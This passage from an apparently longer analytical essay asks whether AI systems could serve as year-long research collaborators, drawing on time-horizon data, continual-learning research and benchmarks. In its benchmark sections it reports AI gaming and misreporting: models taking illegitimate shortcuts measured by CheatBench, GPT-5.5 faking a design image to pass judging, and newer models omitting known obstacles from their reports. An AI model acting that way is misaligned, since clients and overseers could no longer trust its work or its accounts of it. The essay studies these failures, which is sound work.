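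METR's November update includes some work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. The economist and her partner faced that kind of choice in the first month of their project.

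## Is a year-long project more than many short tasks?

The economist's choice of question affects everything she and her partner do afterwards, but most of that work consists of ordinary tasks that take days or weeks, such as requesting records, running calculations and drafting sections. If a year-long project is little more than a series of such tasks, a system that can do each of them nearly meets the close-collaborator definition. But a system could pass every test METR sets and still be a poor partner if the project involves much more.

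### The case for splitting projects up

Ngo stops his scale at a year because he thinks each part of a longer project can usually be done without knowing the whole, though knowing it often helps. The same reasoning seems to apply to projects of a year or less, so perhaps nobody has to keep the whole of a one-year project in mind. Ngo, however, regards staying coherent over time as a very hard problem.

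A second argument draws on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which uses a one-month horizon as a landmark partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. An AI that could handle month-long tasks might be able to pick up a project's background as a new colleague does. The other eleven months might then require no new kind of ability.

In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo expects developers to get systems that are good at long tasks by training them mostly on short ones, with a little extra training on long ones. He attributes to Cotra and others the opposing view that systems will need a great deal of practice at long tasks. If he is right, a system that is good at month-long projects might need only a little more training to handle year-long ones.

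### Fermat's Last Theorem

Ngo's example of a very long project is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* replied that, at least in mathematics, finding the right way to split up a problem is often the hard part.

The history of the proof supports the commenter. Andrew Wiles worked on it in secret for seven years before announcing it in June 1993 (Quanta Magazine, 2019). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a reviewer's question then revealed a serious hole in the argument. The repair took another year, and his former student Richard Taylor joined him partway through. Wiles was close to giving up when he realised that a method he had already rejected would work. Other mathematicians can now study the proof as a series of separate results, but nobody could have listed those results for Wiles at the start,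 because finding them was most of the work.

Anthropic reports that in 2026 a team of its Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite Wiles's proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The result contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. The list of steps already existed, since the agents followed a simplified form of Wiles's argument. A researcher also occasionally told them which part to do next.

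Even though the route was known, the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher moved them to a platform that kept a graph of how statements depended on each other. A good plan can turn a huge project into thousands of short tasks, but somebody has to supply the plan and keep it up to date, though future systems may do this themselves. Anthropic notes that other recent AI work, on the Riemann hypothesis, produced new mathematics.

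The commenter's objection is also narrower than it first appears, because they guessed that a very fast system that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate could match a mathematician's work over one year, but not over 50. The economist's project is probably easier to plan than Wiles's. She and her partner could write a sensible list of steps in the first month, though they would have to replace much of it in the third.

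### How errors add up over 50 weeks

Suppose a project consists of 50 one-week steps, and a system has a 95% chance of completing each. If a single failure ruins the project, the chance of finishing it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the system catches and repairs 90% of its failures, only 0.5% of steps fail permanently, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%.

More generally, if there are *n* steps, each fails with probability *f*, and the system repairs a share *r* of the failures, the chance of success is:

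P = (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

| Success rate on each step | No repairs | 50% repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |

Over a long project, noticing and repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. A system that fails at one step in ten but repairs 90% of its failures does as well as one that fails at one step in 100 and repairs none.

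The Fermat project is an extreme case. For even a 50% chance that all 29,500 theorems were correct, uncaught errors would have to occur in fewer than about one theorem in 43,000. Lean makes this possible by rejecting any proof with a missing step. Even Lean isn't perfect, since the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). But most projects have nothing nearly as good for catching mistakes.

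METR has some evidence on how well agents recover from mistakes. Its researchers labelled 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, from 2024. More than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's 32. However, half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also reports that all the agents often had trouble judging their own solutions when they had no test to run, so the repair rate depends on the task as well as the system.

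The model makes several assumptions that affect the result:

- **Failures are independent.** As GPT-5's results showed, a model can fail at the same task every time. Trying again won't repair a failure of that kind, so somebody else has to step in.
- **Repairs are quick.** At a 95% success rate, the system should expect two or three failures in 50 weeks. Fixing one in the same week is cheap, but a mistake from week five that comes to light in week 40 could undo most of a year's work.
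- **Any unrepaired failure is fatal.** This is too pessimistic for many projects, since a good paper can survive a weak section.
- **The steps are known in advance.** Wiles's weren't, and the economist's changed.

It also matters who corrects the mistakes. If the economist catches most of them, the project may succeed, but she is doing more than she would with a human partner, so the system doesn't meet the definition.

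METR's measurements allow a rough check on the version without repairs. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For the recent models in METR's data, it is roughly five to ten times as long. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than it would if the risk were constant. This might be because agents recover from mistakes, but it might also be because a model always completes some long tasks and always fails others.

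People also rely on repairs. When METR applied its method to the professionals it had hired, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Still, people who often fail at tasks of a few hours finish projects that take years.

### What a year adds

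Even a perfect list of steps wouldn't turn the project into 50 separate tasks, because a partner who starts a step in week 40 already knows what happened in the first 39 weeks. METR got a sense of how much that kind of knowledge helps when it gave outside contractors a few real problems from its own software. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If research were similar, a step that took the economist's partner one week might take five weeks or more for a system that started without that knowledge. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, so the exact ratio isn't reliable.

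METR also tried AI models from 2024 on the same problems. The models knew the software tools, which contractors often didn't, but seemed to struggle with the wider context of the code. They failed in all 30 attempts to write simple comments in ten files, a job that was among the easiest for the maintainers and took them less than five minutes.

Goals can also change during a year. Most of METR's tasks stay the same unless the agent changes something, but the economist's rival might publish first, or a new law might make a different question more urgent. Her partner would then have to work out which parts of the old plan still make sense.

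Most projects also depend on other people. The economist needs an official to release the data and a referee to approve the paper. An assistant can write a polite email to the official in seconds, but it is harder to know when to send a reminder and when to look for the data elsewhere.

Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve months of work, also takes time to develop. Researchers improve it partly by seeing how their earlier choices turned out. A system that only does separate month-long tasks might never find out whether the direction it chose in January was still good in October.

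### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this kind of learning is the main thing missing from current systems. He reports spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what worked and adjusting, but the models didn't improve this way.

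Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No set of instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by blowing into it and listening. In his view, users can only teach language models by improving the instructions.

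Patel accepts that models learn within a session. If he rewrites the first few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one get better, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Some tools summarise a long session so that the model can continue. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. The economist's partner faced the same danger in month eight, when the project notes contained only "dropped wage data".

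Patel would bet at even odds on 2032 as the year AI learns any office job as easily as a person does. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that companies have been slow to adopt AI because it lacks abilities like this, and he rejects the explanation that new technology just takes time to spread.

The replies published with Patel's June essay mostly agree that the gap exists but expect it to close sooner or matter less than he does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks AI is worse at this because it needs more examples and judges its own work less reliably, though both are improving. He also thought that for most useful tasks, weak agents were a bigger problem than the lack of learning on the job, since they couldn't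 match a programmer given three hours. Agents' time horizons have grown a lot since then, so the lack of learning on the job may now account for more of the gap.

An *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds on AI learning flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel on how hard the problem is, while Amodei said it might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Research papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 still treat the problem as open.

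### Are written notes enough?

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared, no leading model could update its weights from experience after release. To use that experience, a model has to rely on its context window, which holds text such as the current conversation and any notes.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this may be enough to be quite useful. It predicts that models will get better at writing notes, summarising long sessions and finding information in longer contexts, without any change in how they work. It also describes a problem with notes, in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant, whereas Claude ignored it.

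Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that notes can replace real learning. In the comments on his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a language model that is trained on data containing nothing about linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it still couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks.

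Byrnes's reason is that a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, processing the context through a fixed number of layers each time. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrices, which depend on other ideas. Byrnes thinks this takes more steps in sequence than the layers allow. A human student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she learned, so sentences that made no sense at first might become clear later. The model's weights stay the same, so it would have to make sense of the textbook from scratch for every token.

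Another commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out and use that explanation when it produces the next token. With training, it might learn to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes are only more text. Nobody has tested which of them is right. Byrnes also warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

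Notes would probably be enough for much of the economist's project, because most of what her partner learns is new facts about familiar things. A note such as "The government changed its definition of wages" is easy to write and to understand later. Byrnes's objection is more serious for projects that require inventing new concepts, as work in mathematics sometimes does.

### Research on memory

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers mostly at Berkeley, compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: software tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. The researchers kept testing it on all three.

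A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its results in finance by almost 40%, but it lost nearly all of this gain when it moved on to biology. A method that updated the weights while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour was the only one that finished no worse than it started on all three tasks.

Another experiment was more like a project because the model's earlier actions changed the situation it faced later. With either a written playbook or changes to its weights, the model did better than the original at every length tested, but success still fell as the chain of tasks grew. The researchers conclude that written instructions alone are insufficient in most settings. This may be too pessimistic for larger models, which could make better use of notes. A project team could also keep separate notes on finance and biology so that one set didn't replace the other.

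The drawback of keeping everything is the amount of rereading. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if a system rereads all its notes each time it adds to them, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of updates. A system that added 500 tokens of notes on each of 250 working days and reread them all once a day would end the year with 125,000 tokens of notes, but would have read about 15.7 million. The paper proposes a separate store that can keep growing while the model sees only a small part of it at a time.

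Other designs discard information. In *Continuous Context Management* (2026), an agent rewrites its memory after every action and can no longer see earlier exchanges, so it loses anything it didn't save. *CLaaS* (2026) compares updating a model's weights with a simpler system that collects feedback in its prompt and drops the oldest entries once the prompt reaches 20,000 tokens. The simpler system would be a bad choice for the economist, because the reason for abandoning the wage records in month three would be among the first entries dropped.

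*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) aims to remove the need for notes by training a model to store each new text in its weights. The training rewards the model for learning new material without forgetting earlier material, and the model learns which parts of itself to change. This is closer to what Patel wants, but remembering a series of texts is still much less than becoming a better editor.

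### Training time instead of task length

In a 2023 comment on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes suggested that task length might be the wrong thing to measure. He borrowed a question from Cal Newport's *Deep Work*: how many months would it take to train a bright recent graduate to do this task? For language models, he would replace the graduate with someone who had read the whole internet.

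Byrnes gives the example of a person who spends weeks taking apart a strange machine unlike anything described online. Afterwards, she can answer a question about it in a second, but her answer depends on those weeks of learning. He had done something similar when he helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two, he could immediately list the effects of changing the laser's power.

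Ngo objected that a graduate needs no training to finish a long video game, summarise a whole book or spend a month planning an event, yet the AI of 2023 could do none of these. He thought his measure covered what mattered in Byrnes's, because a month-long research task includes whatever the researcher learns while doing it.

Byrnes still thought that two month-long tasks could differ enormously. He expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, but thought a month of original lidar research would remain beyond language models without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than Byrnes did.

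Length and training time both seem useful for the close-collaborator definition. Length measures how long the system has to stay on course, and training time measures how much it has to learn that nobody has written down. Translating a series of novels and inventing a new kind of sensor could each take a year, but a system without continual learning would probably find the second much harder. An examiner could include both kinds of project and report the results separately.

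### Messy tasks and tidy tasks

METR has tested whether messier tasks are harder for AI agents than other tasks of the same length. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, two contractors and a researcher gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for each of 16 features of real work it had, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, or mistakes that can't be undone. The researchers then compared agents' success rates with the rates predicted from task length alone.

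Each extra messy feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. For example, if length alone predicted 70% success, a task with three more messy features than usual would have a success rate of about 46%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

The estimate probably exaggerates the effect because METR chose features it already expected to trouble AI models. Few short tasks were very messy, so the comparison is more reliable for long ones. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may struggle with different things.

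METR found no sign that AI progress was slower on messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier half. If that continued, messiness would delay but not prevent AI's success at real projects.

However, the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. If each feature lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, the rate for such a paper would be between 47 and 96 points lower than for an average task. The higher figure can't be right for a task that agents complete half the time, since a success rate can't fall below zero. METR's data can't show how far the rate would actually fall, because they include no task as messy as the economist's paper.

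## How could the definition be tested, and how do current systems do?

The obvious way to test the definition is to have people do year-long projects, some with a human partner and some with an AI, and compare the results. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be slow and expensive, but the cheaper tests all leave out something that a year with a close collaborator involves.

### A direct test

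Suppose an examiner recruits researchers, designers and other professionals who each have a project that would take two people about a year of remote work. Each project leader names a human partner she could realistically recruit. The examiner sorts the projects into pairs of similar difficulty and tosses a coin to decide which leader in each pair works with the partner she named and which works with the AI. The leaders don't choose for themselves, because those most eager to use AI might also have the easiest projects.

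Before work begins, the examiner has to decide what counts as success, how much the AI may cost, and how many hours the project leader may work. The limit on hours prevents the leader from rescuing a project by doing her partner's share. During the year, software could log the leader's hours, and she could record each correction she makes and who first noticed each mistake.

At the end, outside experts judge the results without knowing which teams included an AI. The judges might recognise the AI's prose style, so an editor could rewrite every report in the same style. The examiner could also ask the judges to guess which teams had used AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, the judging wasn't blind.

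A third group of leaders who work alone would also help. If 80% of them succeed, an 80% success rate with the AI may only mean that the projects didn't need a partner.

### How many projects would it take?

If each group has *n* projects and both groups succeed at rate *p*, the 95% interval on the difference between their success rates extends about this far in each direction:

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

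With 20 projects per group and 80% success in each, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 25 percentage points. That result would be consistent with an AI as good as a human partner, but also with one that lowered the success rate from 80% to 55%.

The table shows how quickly the cost rises, assuming 80% success in both groups and $100,000 for a year of one person's work. A project with a human partner uses two person-years, and a project with an AI uses one.

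| Projects per group | Margin (percentage points) | Person-years | Cost of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±25 | 60 | $6 million |
| 50 | ±16 | 150 | $15 million |
| 123 | ±10 | 369 | $37 million |
| 492 | ±5 | 1,476 | $148 million |

The computing, the judges and the leaders who work alone would all cost extra.

Even 123 projects per group may be too few. No trial can show exactly that the AI is at least as good as a human partner, so the examiner has to choose how large a shortfall to tolerate. Suppose the limit is ten points, so the AI passes only if the whole confidence interval is above −10. If the margin of error is also ten points, the AI would pass only if its group did better than the human group in that trial, and an AI exactly as good as the human partners would fail about half the time. To give such an AI an 80% chance of passing, the examiner would need about 250 projects per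 group.

The examiner could reduce these numbers by giving both teams in a pair the same project, although the leaders would then be working on someone else's idea. If results within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, half as many projects would give the same margin. Detailed grades would also help, because they provide more information than a verdict of success or failure.

Unreliable judges would make an inferior AI look more like a human partner than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If both committees made random mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 15% of the time. With that error rate, a true gap of 20 points between the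 two groups of projects would look like a gap of 14.

The model would also be obsolete by the end of the trial. At METR's latest rate, the best time horizon grows tenfold in a year. The examiner could switch to a better model whenever one came out, but then the leaders would be working with a series of partners, each using notes left by earlier ones. Keeping one model for the whole year seems better. A pass would still be informative, because later models would probably pass too, but a failure would be little evidence about the models available by then.

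### Shorter tests

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that takes several days. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge designs the work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

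Since the judge can invent any job, developers can't tune their models to the test as they can to a fixed benchmark. The training period also tests learning on the job. But a single job covers only one kind of work, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs an AI would have to pass. A few days are also too short to show whether an AI would abandon a plan after two months of work. Ng would welcome a competition in which every AI failed, because he thinks this would reduce the hype about AGI. That seems a good reason to have someone neutral choose the judges.

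The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a long, adversarial version of Turing's imitation game. The AI talks for at least two hours with judges who are experts on how AI systems fail, and the human participants try to help the judges expose it. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five participants, half of the judges only have to rate it as more human than one of them.

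This is much harder than fooling an ordinary person for a few minutes, but the test still measures whether an AI seems human. An AI would fail if it admitted to being an AI, and might fail if its answers were too fast or too good, though none of these would make it a worse partner for the economist.

Prediction markets on AGI also need a rule for when to pay out. Under one draft rule, based on Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, AGI arrives when it commonly makes sense to use an AI instead of hiring a person for remote work. This rule takes cost and speed into account, but an employer might prefer a mediocre AI because it costs almost nothing, or hire a person because the law requires it. The market's author has suggested ignoring legal and public-relations reasons for hiring people, but then someone has to guess what employers would have done if those reasons didn't exist.

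Hiring data wouldn't easily settle whether an AI system meets the definition. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. AI can therefore create some freelance jobs while taking over others, so total hiring is a poor measure of what it can do.

| Test | Length | How the AI passes | What the test leaves out |
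|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-AGI Test | Several days | It does an unannounced job as well as a skilled human | Long-term plans and a lasting partnership |
| Long adversarial Turing test | At least two hours | Half of the judges find it more human than a fifth of the people | Useful work |
| Remote-worker market rule | Not fixed | Using it commonly makes more sense than hiring a person | Quality apart from price; shared decisions |

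### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do work that professionals have already done. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

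These evaluators know which version the professional made, so the judging isn't blind. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with three of them voting on each result. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because almost all of the early results were failures, and evaluators could have agreed 100% of the time by rejecting everything.

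Scores have risen quickly:

| AI agent | Share of projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached about 20%. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but Fable 5's 15.8% is only 38 of 240 projects, so chance alone could have moved its score by about five points in either direction.

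A more generous test setup may also explain part of the rise. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the limit was $50 for the three newest models in the table, except Fable 5, which had $150 because it costs more to run. These models also had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

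The index reveals little about partnership. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, the latter being about a seventieth of a work-year. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this index and similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

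Some of the failures would still matter in a longer project. Scale Labs found that 36% of the failures it analysed involved incomplete work and 15% involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. Nearly half involved poor-quality work, and the categories overlap. The analysis covered older agents, so the proportions may have changed.

Surprisingly, the models' success rates didn't fall as the projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects METR's time-horizon method for this kind of work. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a fast video game. A year-long project might be more feasible than METR's curve suggests, as long as the AI can do every kind of work the project involves. But even a very long time horizon in software wouldn't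 show that the AI can do the other kinds of work.

### Can AI judge the results?

An AI judge would make a direct test much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and calibrated it on four older agents. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

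The AI judge ranked models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated how often the newer ones succeeded. An examiner could use it to choose the best AI for the trial, but not to decide whether that AI was as good as a human.

GPT-5.5's bathroom shows how an AI judge can be fooled. The picture looked good, but the model had faked it with an image generator instead of producing it from its 3D design, which was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the design in the right program and look around. Current AI systems are weak at using 3D design software, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the AI it is judging.

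The Center for AI Safety has since developed CheatBench, which measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, while the next lowest was 39% and Grok's was 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both benchmarks, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can help. People would generally expect a human collaborator not to need that reminder.

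### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing the economist's kind of project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed too much for the model to be reliable.

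Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and separate funds for experiments. It had full internet access but couldn't look up the answer, because the original papers weren't public. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from one to six, they gave the paper on personas a two and the paper on tables a one, both clear rejections.

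The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before seeing the results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

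The agents also had reasonable ideas. Reviewers said that their first hypotheses resembled those the original authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

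In month three, the economist had to worry about an assistant that wouldn't give up on bad data. These agents abandoned their good ideas too early, then stuck to weak ones. Knowing when to give up means avoiding both mistakes, and a rule such as "be more persistent" would fix the first but make the second worse.

The agents also handled criticism badly. Each could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and noticed many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

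Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents often replaced an exciting claim with an honest negative result, as a partner should when the evidence supports it, but their experiments were too weak to support the negative results either.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. These biases probably matter less when the work is this poor than they would in a close case. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, so a new trial might turn out differently.

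The study also tested agents working alone. A human partner might have objected on the first day that the dataset was too small, and the agent might then have done much better work.

### Research with a score

Agents have an advantage when a computer can score their work, because they can keep trying changes and see which ones help. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) reports results on 45 AI research tasks from about 60 researchers. Each task starts with a working solution, and the score is the percentage of the gap between that solution and a perfect result that the agent closes. For example, an agent that raises accuracy from 11% to 74% closes 63 of the 89 points, or 71% of the gap.

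The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks involving pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Perfect results may be impossible on some tasks, so excellent researchers might also score well below 100%, and the models' scores are not percentages of a human researcher's ability.

Another benchmark, FrontierML, tests whether agents can spend money well. In *Import AI 481*, Jack Clark (2026) describes 21 tasks in which agents get $10, $50 or $200 for computing and data. The stronger agents reliably do better with more money, in contrast to the unspent budgets in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Newer models may be better at using resources, but it is also easier to spend $200 sensibly when the goal is to raise a score than when the agent must first decide what is worth finding out.

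The best model passes 45.9% of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which are long professional tasks with verifiable results. That is more than twice the best rate on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks' tasks differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone, but it fits the general pattern.

Software ports are a good example of large projects with a built-in check. One engineer oversaw an 11-day port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Anthropic owns Bun, so this isn't independent evidence of what AI can do. A port also starts from a finished program that shows what the new one should do, so somebody had already made most of the decisions about what to build, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

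### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies have the best evidence on long collaborations, because their researchers work with the newest models every day, but they also choose what to measure and publish. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

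Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In October, the success rate for tasks of that length was 35%. If people still had to intervene in half of the successes then, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks on their own.

The percentage doesn't show how often a human intern doing the same work would have needed help. It also doesn't distinguish between answering a sensible question in one line and spending an afternoon finding a mistake.

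Anthropic used a different measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and as with the AI judge for freelance projects, such ratings can be far from human ones. The increase is probably more informative than the exact figure, if the models rated the work the same way throughout.

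OpenAI's latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This would be a serious fault in a collaborator. If the economist's partner knew in month three that the wage records were unsuitable and didn't mention it, good calculations would only make the problem harder to find.

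thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is right, this pair achieved far more than most human pairs do in a year. But the result doesn't show how they divided the work. To count it as evidence that Claude meets the close-collaborator definition, an examiner would need a record of who suggested each main idea and who noticed when one failed.

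### Which parts of collaboration has anyone tested?

The table separates the parts of a collaborator's job, because current systems are much better at some of them than others.

| Part of the job | Best evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out technical work for several days | Kirgis and colleagues, independent of the AI companies | Shown in two research projects |
| Suggesting sensible ideas | The same study | Shown, though the ideas resembled the authors' own |
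| Producing finished work that a client would accept | Remote Labor Index, independent | Fails on about four projects in five |
| Deciding which ideas deserve more time | Kirgis and colleagues | Failed in both projects, with models from mid-2026 |
| Using criticism to change the plan | The same study | Failed, though the critics were AI systems |
| Working without frequent help | OpenAI, self-reported | More than half of longer successes needed intervention |
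| Leading research under supervision | Anthropic, self-reported and rated by its own models | 26% of its research and development |
| Learning a partner's strengths and habits over months | None | Not measured |
| Disagreeing with a partner, and backing down when she is right | None | Not measured in a long project |
| Saving a partner as much time over a year as a human would | None | Not measured |

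The last three rows most distinguish a close collaborator from a capable contractor. Given the failures elsewhere in the table, the systems tested probably would not have met the definition, but we can't tell from those failures how close the newest systems are.

An examiner could test some of the missing parts without waiting a year. For example, an AI could replace one member of a human pair for two weeks, eight months into a project, with access to all of the pair's notes and files. A newly recruited person would do the same on a matched project. The examiner could then check whether each newcomer understands why the pair abandoned earlier plans and objects when the remaining partner proposes to repeat one.

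Two weeks is a twenty-fifth of a work-year, so a trial with 123 two-week projects per group would take about 15 person-years instead of 369. At the same rate of pay, the labour would cost about $1.5 million. The examiner could repeat the trial whenever a much better model came out, but only a longer trial could show whether the partnership improved with time.

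## How far does the definition move the forecast?

Until someone runs such a trial, any date for AI that can be a close collaborator for a year is a forecast. Published forecasts for AGI and similar milestones run from 2028 to the end of the century. They differ because some forecasters expect slower progress than others and because some have a different event in mind. A headline like "researchers expect AGI in 2042" doesn't show which of these explains the date. To separate them, one can compare similar people's answers to different questions, then different people's answers to the same question.

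### Every task or every job

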